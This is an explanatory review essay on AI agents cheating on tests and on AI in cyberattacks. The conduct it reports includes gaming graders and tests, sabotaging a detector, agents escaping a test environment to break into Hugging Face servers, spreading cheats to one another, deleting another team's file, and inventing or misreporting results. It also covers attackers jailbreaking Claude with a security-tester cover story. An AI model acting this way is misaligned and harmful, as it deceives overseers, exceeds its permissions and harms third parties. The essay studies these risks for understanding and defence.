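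*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often AI agents cheat by giving them programming tasks they can't pass honestly. It takes ordinary tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is a cheat. This removes the usual need to read through an agent's work and judge whether the solution is honest. In one version, with a single altered test per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Stronger models generally cheated more often.

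These rates come from tasks that researchers had chosen or built to tempt the models, and they would be much lower in ordinary work.

### What a model learns when cheating pays

Reward hacking is a more serious problem if models that cheat on programming tests also misbehave in other ways. In November 2025 a team at Anthropic tested whether they do in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a partly trained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew could be cheated in these ways.

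The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to show more misconduct of other kinds in tests, though the training had rewarded none of it. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of attempts.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. What the model learned from cheating seems to have depended on whether the cheating broke a rule. The researchers had chosen the tasks and supplied the documents, so the experiment shows that cheating can lead to other misconduct, but not how often it does in normal training. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news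 article, mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, which also found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

Training may also lead a model to act on its beliefs about the grader, the program or model that assigns the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

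One example doesn't measure a tendency, and a model may distrust what it reads in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on fictional articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

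grader gap = rate of compact loops in the first copy − rate in the second copy.

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the leadership, and zero for one influenced by neither. Both copies were exposed to text about compact loops equally often, so the comparison rules out the simpler explanation that such exposure makes a model write more compact loops.

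Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several stages of a training run for o3. The gap in the grader's favour grew as reinforcement learning went on, while gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the leadership, stayed small. To check the method, they measured a model that Redwood Research, a non-profit, had trained to hack its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. In further tests, the late-stage o3 model's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

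The o3 run had no safety training, so these figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. But the trend matters to any developer who relies on test scores, because a model that acts on what it predicts the grader will reward may behave well only when it predicts it will be graded.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws, to measure how well its agents could write exploits. The agents left their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, to get the benchmark's answers.

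Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, but not which model powered the system. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

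METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been helping each other cheat and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common aim was to learn how the test's scorer worked, not just to take answers.

The incident involved both instructed and uninstructed exploitation. OpenAI had told the agents to write exploits and had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work. But it had assigned them particular flaws in particular programs, and Hugging Face was not among the targets. Attacking a company would have been a larger departure from instructions for an agent that had not been asked to hack anything.

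In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the models "hyperfocused" on solving the test, a word that describes their behavior without explaining it. In its later technical report, the company looked for the cause in training.

OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the models and found that they had been earning rewards for shortcuts. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, and submitted the original code as its answer. The answer matched perfectly and earned the reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

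In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a specific last-updated time on a simulated social media site. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its web browser was running with administrator rights, and used them to change the time. It again received the reward.

OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that in one of them agents also increasingly probed computers outside the limits of their task. Most of the cheating was much milder than a break-in. For example, agents found answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that new ones get through as tasks become more complex and models more capable.

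OpenAI also points out that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise. A programmer who finds the answer in a project's history usually saves the employer time. Using that history is cheating only if the exercise is meant to test whether the programmer can solve the problem without it, but the reward in these tasks depended only on the answer.

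This explanation fits the evidence but has not been tested directly. OpenAI established that training rewarded shortcuts and that shortcuts became more common, but it did not train a second model without those rewards to see whether that model would leave Hugging Face alone. The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues makes the explanation more plausible, because rewards for cheating did lead to other misconduct there.

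### Why unsolvable tasks and long runs favour exploits

Wang and colleagues had warned that some ExploitGym flaws might be impossible to exploit. OpenAI checked its records and found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on a shared, improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one (93/198 divided by 7/700).

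Suppose an agent tries one approach after another, and each try has a 5% chance of solving the task as intended and a 0.1% chance of finding a shortcut that also scores. If the agent continues until something works, it ends up with the shortcut in 0.1/(5 + 0.1), or about 2%, of cases. Allowing more tries won't raise this figure, because the agent nearly always finds the intended solution first.

Now suppose that the task has no intended solution. The probability that the agent has found a shortcut after n tries is

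1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. On an unsolvable task, persistence only gives the agent more chances to find something it shouldn't use. Some of the 198 tasks may have a solution that no model has found, but that makes no difference to an agent with no workable approach.

OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. The test gave no credit for correctly reporting that a flaw could not be exploited, so stopping early would have gained them nothing. To measure the agents' full abilities, OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. The longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board.

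When unsolvable tasks turn up in training, even a few can teach a model a good deal about cheating. Wen and colleagues trained their attackers with a formula that compares each attempt with the average of a group of eight. If four honest attempts and one cheat succeed, all five have an advantage of about 0.8, and training strengthens the honest method along with the cheat. If the task is unsolvable and only the cheat succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, and training makes the seven honest attempts less likely. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem has a proper solution. The social media task with no way to set the time was one of these unsolvable tasks.

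AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a similar incident, in a hacking exercise that the institute had accidentally made unsolvable. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less carefully built systems.

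OpenAI names a third factor, the messages between agents. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this led them to cooperate where it had provided no such tool. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) supports the idea that agents pick up cheating from each other. In its 17 experiments, 20,111 agents running on six leading models could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

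Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred agents from copying it. When Vaid changed only its label, most agents still copied a cheat labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had turned it down, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In a large group of agents working on unsolvable tasks, one agent finding a shortcut can therefore be enough for cheating to spread.

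### Disabled safeguards, familiar methods and marketing

Security specialists disagreed about how significant the incident was. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a diary entry from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer security monitoring group, gave three reasons not to conclude that "the sky is falling". First, OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, so the test measured the most the models could do, not how a customer's model would behave. Second, the agents used a familiar kind of attack, combining exposed passwords with unknown flaws, and only the lack of human direction was new. Third, the account came from OpenAI, which stood to gain from a story about how powerful its models were.

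Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, rejects the claim that the incident was a marketing stunt. He counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in the online discussion of the incident, and replies that anyone who calls it a stunt must believe that Hugging Face took part. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI came forward, and had reported it to the police.

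Willison has the stronger argument. SANS Internet Storm Center had recommended treating the account as marketing until somebody independent confirmed it. METR and Redwood Research did so in August, when they published their findings from about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Their confirmation is limited because OpenAI supplied the records and the investigators did not examine how well its safeguards worked. A company can also describe a real accident in flattering terms, but the break-in itself is no longer in doubt.

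The point about safeguards is stronger, and OpenAI has since produced evidence for it. After the incident, the company built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, it ran the model with the standing instructions and surrounding program that customers get with Codex, its coding agent. The rate of attacks was less than 1% of the rate with the sparse instructions OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out, and found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

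A hundredfold drop is large, but the remaining attack rate depends on the starting rate, which OpenAI did not give. If 10% of runs had led to an attack without the production setup, up to 1,000 in a million comparable runs (0.1%) would still do so with it. However, few customers ask for anything like ExploitGym, and OpenAI's production filters should block most such requests before they reach a model.

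Instructions also work less well on some models than on others. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. With no instruction about cheating, 37.1% of successful runs involved it, and excluding those cheats lowered the models' average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. A strict prompt that listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more with an added instruction than without one. Agents also changed how they cheated, searching the web less and probing the testing system more.

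Missing safeguards explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they went looking for the answers. That tendency came from training, and a production setup restrains it without removing it. Ward makes the related objection that, in every case he collected, a person could switch off the safeguard meant to stop the model. Developers do switch safeguards off, because they need to know what a model can do without them, and they often run these tests on their most capable model.

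The methods were familiar, but that is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Equifax attackers used familiar methods too. SANS Internet Storm Center also noted that the best models solved only 10% to 20% of the tasks in benchmarks such as ExploitGym. Those tasks gave a single agent one assigned flaw and limited time, whereas in July hundreds of agents shared what they found and could choose any flaw that worked.

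Agents running on models from Anthropic as well as OpenAI took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation, according to Stokel-Walker's August 2026 Scientific American article, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

### How often current models cheat

AISI published its own figures on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility. The institute used a language model to search records of its hacking exercises for attempts to go beyond the scope of the task or break its rules. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news article, all five models tried to cheat: GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI regards these rates as minimums because the monitoring model may have missed some attempts.

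The more capable models did not cheat more often, unlike in *ImpossibleBench*. AISI concludes that a developer's training methods matter a great deal, not just a model's ability. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half of the time. METR had received better answers a year earlier.

The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026 for its safety tests. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), in one scenario an agent assigned to free disk space deleted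 a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
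| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little, and the order of the best models could easily change if the test were repeated. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in good relations with them, but it pays for the public tests itself and publishes the data.

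These figures don't show a fall from the rates of 8% to 14% that AISI measured in July, because the two sets of tests differ. AISI's exercises required hacking, while Gray Swan's scenarios are everyday jobs, and some of AISI's models were older. A model that behaves well in everyday jobs may still cheat when it has a task it can't solve, a great deal of time, and a scorer that accepts only success. The results of Højmark and colleagues are another reason for caution, since a model may be honest because it recognises that its honesty is being tested.

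Comparisons within the table are more reliable. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. OpenAI's newest models have the lowest rates. GPT-6.2 Astra is also among the most capable models in the world, so a highly capable model does not necessarily cheat often on everyday work.

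## AI in real attacks, and whether attackers or defenders gain

The best models now seldom cheat on everyday work, but people can still tell them to break into systems. Since 2025, AI developers and security companies have described a series of attacks in which criminals and spies did this with AI agents. In the early cases, a person directed the agent closely. By late 2026, at least one attacker had automated every step from a newly released patch to an attack.

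### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included government bodies, health care providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, whereas ransomware gangs usually encrypt a victim's files and sell the key.

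The agent scanned thousands of remote-access servers for weaknesses, collected passwords, helped with the break-ins and sorted the stolen records. It then analysed each victim's finances to suggest a ransom, and wrote the note. The criminal gave it a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic says Claude still made some of the larger decisions, such as which data to take.

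The agent let one person do work that would normally take a team, though none of these steps was new. Anthropic gives no figure for what the victims paid, so it is unclear how profitable the method was.

### A state-linked campaign and its critics

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed that a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

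The group's software split each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the operators claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People chose the targets and decided when to start an attack, whether to use stolen passwords on other machines, and what data to take.

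Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security specialists doubted the account. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card dismissed it as a marketing stunt. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, did not believe attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Murray (2025) wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that many people in the industry were unimpressed and found the AI's role unclear.

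Beaumont's objection is the strongest, because without those traces outsiders could not verify Anthropic's claims. The figure of 80% to 90% is also easy to misread, because it measures a share of the work. An agent that sends several requests a second will do most of the work even if a person makes every important decision.

Tentler's doubt looks weaker now. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone directing them, and Google has found automated attacks in its own investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every type of attacker it investigated had adopted the methods of the November campaign. These later cases make the 2025 account more believable, but they can't show how much Claude did in that campaign.

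In one of the newer cases, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. In another case, a criminal collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from the accounts of over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of that work, though people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

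Anthropic argues that commentators worry too much about AI writing exploits in large numbers and too little about how it speeds up every other stage of an attack. It also finds that a sophisticated attack no longer suggests a sophisticated attacker. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, likewise question whether investigators can judge how dangerous attackers are by their technical skill or range of techniques.

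### From patch to exploit without a person

Google's investigators reported a similar progression during 2026. In May they described the first zero-day exploit that they believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that finding it early may have prevented this. In September they described an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up AI agents there that compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. At that point, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets.

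In November, Google reported that its investigators had found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system that used several language models. Markovic (2026) describes the system in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch to find the flaw the patch had removed, then wrote and launched an exploit for it. Someone had built the system and connected it to the models, but nobody had to approve individual attacks. Comments in its settings were in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

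The same server held stolen data, but it also held ordinary hacking scripts, including some for guessing passwords, so the stolen data doesn't show how many break-ins came from the automatic exploits. One comment called the system a "pilot".

A patch shows an attacker which lines of code were wrong, whereas finding a zero-day may require searching millions of lines. Google thinks attackers may find working from patches the more efficient use of language models, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

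When language models write exploits, defenders have very little time to install the patch. In late August, attackers used two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. After the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a new campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations, and investigators believe language models wrote its exploits too. An organisation that installed the fix within a week, which would once have been quick, could still have been attacked first.

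### A worm in the laboratory

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, exploited a flaw that had had a patch for months. Installing the patch stopped the worm because it could not switch to another flaw.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model would remove this limitation. They built a worm that studied each machine and chose an attack to suit it, then ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. In an average run, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). It also used published security notices to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training ended.

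The worm used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The worm ran on the computing power of the machines it had taken over, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing and no AI company could have cut it off.

The researchers had planted common vulnerabilities in the network, so the 70% figure does not predict how the worm would perform against a real company. They also left out features that would have hidden the worm, which made it easier to detect and stop. But the worm can change methods, so if defenders repair one flaw, it can look for another on the same machine.

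### A model of the balance

A simple calculation shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose a piece of software contains N exploitable bugs. An attacker finds a share a of them, and defenders find and repair a share d. If the two searches are independent, the attacker can still use

N·a·(1 − d)

bugs. With 1,000 bugs, an attacker who finds 10% and defenders who repair 90%, that is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10.

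Suppose defenders repair 9,000 of 10,000 bugs, and each bug independently has a 1% chance of being usable in an attack. The expected number of usable bugs falls from 100 to 10, but an attacker may need only one. The chance that none of the remaining 1,000 bugs is usable is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Defenders would have to repair about 99.3% of the original 10,000 to have an even chance of leaving no usable bug, which is one reason to build networks in layers.

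The formula also assumes that everyone installs every patch at once. If only a share r of computers has each patch, the average number of bugs usable against a computer is

N·a·(1 − d·r).

With half of the patches installed, the attacker can still use 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.55 = 55 bugs. A device that never receives updates remains vulnerable to all 100 bugs the attacker has found, however hard the defenders work.

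Such a device can even become less safe when defenders repair bugs, because the patches reveal them. Suppose attackers learn to exploit half of the 900 repaired bugs by studying the patches. They can now use those 450 against the device, along with 10 of the unrepaired ones, for a total of 460.

The assumption that attackers and defenders find bugs independently matters just as much. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same bugs, and defenders might repair 99 of the 100 that the attacker finds, but they might repair only 50 if the attacker looks in places the defenders neglect.

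| Situation | Bugs the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| Independent searches, all patches installed | 10 |
| Half of the patches installed | 55 on average |
| Device never updated | 100 |
| Device never updated, and attackers learn from the patches | 460 |
| Both sides find mostly the same bugs, all patches installed | 1 |
| Attacker searches neglected code, all patches installed | 50 |

In every row, the attacker finds the same 10% and the defenders repair 90%. In the fourth row, the attacker also learns of bugs from the patches. We can therefore tell little about who gains from how well each side's models find bugs, unless we also know who installs the patches and where each side looks.

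### Finding bugs before release

Defenders' best advantage is that they can search first. Developers can find and remove a flaw in new code before releasing it, so users have no patch to install and attackers have nothing to study. Schneier expected in 2021 that this would eventually favour defence, although older software would remain exposed for a long time.

There is some evidence that it works. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the company's researchers reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Chrome's developers fixed three within days of introducing them. OpenAI also found a flaw in Firefox that Mozilla patched two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody demonstrated a successful Firefox exploit. The withdrawals suggest that several teams had been relying on the same flaw,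 as in the fifth row of the table, where one repair can ruin many attackers' work.

Whether the supply of bugs will run down depends on how many new ones developers add. Suppose software starts with 1,000 bugs. Each year defenders remove 90% of the bugs present, and developers then add 200 more. The number left after each year's removal falls from 100 to 30 to 23 and settles at about 22. If developers catch 90% of the new bugs before release, it settles at about 2.

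So far, there is little sign that large, old programs are running out of bugs to find. OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and the company found far more exploitable flaws in its October search of Linux than in its July search. A stronger model finds bugs that a weaker one missed, so N in the formula is the number of bugs that the best available model can find, and for now that number may be rising. It can't rise forever in a program that stops changing, but few important programs stop changing.

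### Repair is slower than discovery

Many widely used programs depend on a few maintainers, often volunteers, who have to decide whether each bug report is correct, write or check a patch, and make sure it breaks nothing. Suppose a project receives 30 reports a week and its maintainers can handle 20. The backlog grows by 10 a week, to 520 after a year, and a better bug finder makes it grow faster. If half the reports are mistaken and someone else removes those first, the maintainers receive 15 a week and can keep up.

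In OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to search open-source projects for security flaws. The engineers check every finding by hand, remove duplicates and help write the patches. By the program's announcement in June 2026, they had worked with 19 projects, identified hundreds of security issues and got dozens of patches accepted. OpenAI says that its models still produce many false alarms, and that unchecked reports could add to an already overwhelming backlog. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted first release of Claude Mythos Preview, similarly let participants search their own code.

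The gap between hundreds of issues and dozens of patches is partly because it was still early. But most of the 948 flaws from the October search of Linux were still unrepaired when that study ended. AI can speed up repair as well as discovery. The Trail of Bits engineers used a model to set up a system for fuzzing a project in less than a day, a task they estimated would normally take several weeks. But people still review the patches, and the number of reviewers has not grown at the same rate.

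Browsers largely install patches by themselves, but many routers, cameras and industrial machines never receive an update. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that AI makes these systems worth attacking. Skilled labour used to be expensive, so attackers either concentrated on valuable targets or used crude tools on everyone. An agent can attempt tailored attacks on thousands of small targets, and the attacker can profit even if most of them fail. If an attempt costs $2 and one in a thousand succeeds, each success costs $2,000 on average, and the attacker profits if the average victim is worth more than that.

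In the second half of 2025, flaws in third-party software accounted for 44.5% of the entry routes investigators saw on Google's cloud service, up from 2.9% in the first half, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*. The attackers mostly used flaws that were already public. The data covers only some customers, and one large campaign could account for much of the increase.

Markovic reports that published vulnerabilities and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Attackers used 22 zero-days in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. More published flaws can be a good sign, since defenders publish the flaws they fix. The rise in zero-days is more worrying, but August could have been an unusual month, and these counts don't show how many of the exploits involved AI.

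Defenders also lose time to exploits that don't work. Markovic mentions a flood of broken AI-written exploits in connection with two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites. Both flaws had official patches by October 2026. Until someone tests such an exploit, defenders can't tell whether they face a real emergency.

Chrome's developers can fix a flaw within days, but the maker of a cheap camera may no longer exist. Browsers, major cloud services and other closely watched software will therefore probably become safer, while attackers gain against everything that people update slowly or not at all. Many networks contain both, so an intruder can use a neglected device to reach better-protected machines.

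### Who may use the strongest models

AI developers try to give defenders a lead by restricting their strongest models and blocking requests that look like attacks. Encouragingly, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026, and every hacking case it described involved its less capable models. But Anthropic could report only the misuse it detected, and attackers were doing well enough with the weaker models.

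Attackers can also get around restrictions. In both of the 2025 campaigns, they got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to be security testers. In a later case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so the model was working on another customer's account. Attackers can also run open-weight models, as the laboratory worm did, and remove any safeguards they have. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that such safeguards will slow attackers only for a time.

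The same safeguards can also hinder defenders. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company wanted to reconstruct what the intruding agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading commercial models. This meant submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Such safeguards did not hinder the intruding agents, because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test that led to the attack.

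Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished an analysis in hours that it says would usually take days. It could also run the model on its own computers, so it did not have to send anyone the stolen passwords in the log. According to Fortune (2026), the switch attracted more attention than the attack. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before they need it. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

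That seems right but incomplete. The blocked requests delayed one investigation, while a model that answered everyone would help every attacker who asked. But a provider often can't tell from a request who sent it, because an investigator and an attacker may submit exactly the same commands. It can instead check people's identity and purpose in advance. OpenAI does something like this in Patch the Planet, whose participants receive conditional access to its security tools. Such checks are easier for a well-known project than for a small company that discovers an intruder outside working hours.

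Zhuo and colleagues propose that defenders build agents that can attack. These agents would work only in closed, audited test networks, and developers would use the findings to train other agents for defence alone. The proposal would help defenders predict attacks, but it is hard to keep defensive agents separate from offensive ones. A defensive agent often has to show that a flaw can be exploited to convince a maintainer that it is serious, and that demonstration is much of what an attacker needs.

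## Loopholes in contracts, markets and tax law

In 2021 Schneier predicted that AI would find loopholes in laws and markets as well as flaws in software. He expected finance to come first, because computers can process its rules easily. He imagined giving an AI live financial data, the world's laws and the news, with the goal "maximum profit legally", which he guessed was not far off. He asked how many unknown loopholes an AI would find in the world's tax codes, and thought we would probably know within a decade. He expected hacks of the legislative process to take much longer, because an AI would have to model how people behave, alone and in groups.

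This order depends on how ambiguous each system is, because Schneier saw ambiguity as a near-term defence against AI hacking. Yet he argues in the same essay that flexible norms are easier to hack than rigid rules because flexible norms leave more room for interpretation. The two claims are compatible only while AI handles vague language badly. Language models handle it much better, so most of the remaining protection comes from slow feedback.

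### Programs that hold money

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. It holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to its code, without anyone approving the payments. In November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in Balancer, a service that runs on smart contracts, and took more than $120 million. Smart contracts meet all three of Schneier's conditions because the rules are code, the goal is money, and an attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the blockchain and immediately see whether the balance rises.

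Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how well AI agents exploit smart contracts in a December 2025 study for Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, an agent received the code, a copy of the blockchain, a million units of its currency, and an hour. The attempt succeeded if the agent gained at least 0.1 units. Ten models, with eight attempts each, exploited 207 of the contracts (51%) and took a simulated $550.1 million.

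The models' training data may have included accounts of many of these thefts. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of 34 contracts that attackers exploited after that data ended. Those 19 were worth up to $4.6 million, but two contracts accounted for 92% of that value, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical contract would yield.

The researchers also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and both agents found two flaws. In one contract, the developers had forgotten to mark a reward calculator as read-only, so each use credited the caller with extra tokens. The other contract let anyone collect certain fees if a token's creator had not named a recipient. The exploits were worth $3,694, and running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, for a profit of $218. If the agent had found only the larger flaw, worth about $2,500,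 the search would have lost almost $1,000. Four days after the agents found the fee flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

Other tests have given very different results.

| Test | Cases | Help the agents received | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | 34 thefts after the models' training data ended | Code, balances, starting money, eight attempts | 19 exploited by at least one of three models |
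| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 thefts after mid-February 2026 | Copy of the blockchain, no hints | None exploited |
| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | 12 thefts reported in 2026 | Updated version of the 2025 test, eight attempts | All 12 exploited |
| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 200 past thefts | Type and location of the flaw | On average, 43.7% of the original attacker's profit |

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) checks a benchmark from OpenAI and two partners in which the best agent exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. Most of those flaws came from older code reviews that the models might have seen. On 22 new thefts, the best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but five agents working on every case produced no profitable exploit.

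The set-up probably explains much of this. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves, while the 2025 study supplied balances and plenty of money. Weaker models can't explain it, because Peng and colleagues used models at least as recent as those in the 2025 study. Two months later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 contracts in its test, for a simulated $35 million. The earlier zero is therefore weak evidence of what newer models can do with good tools.

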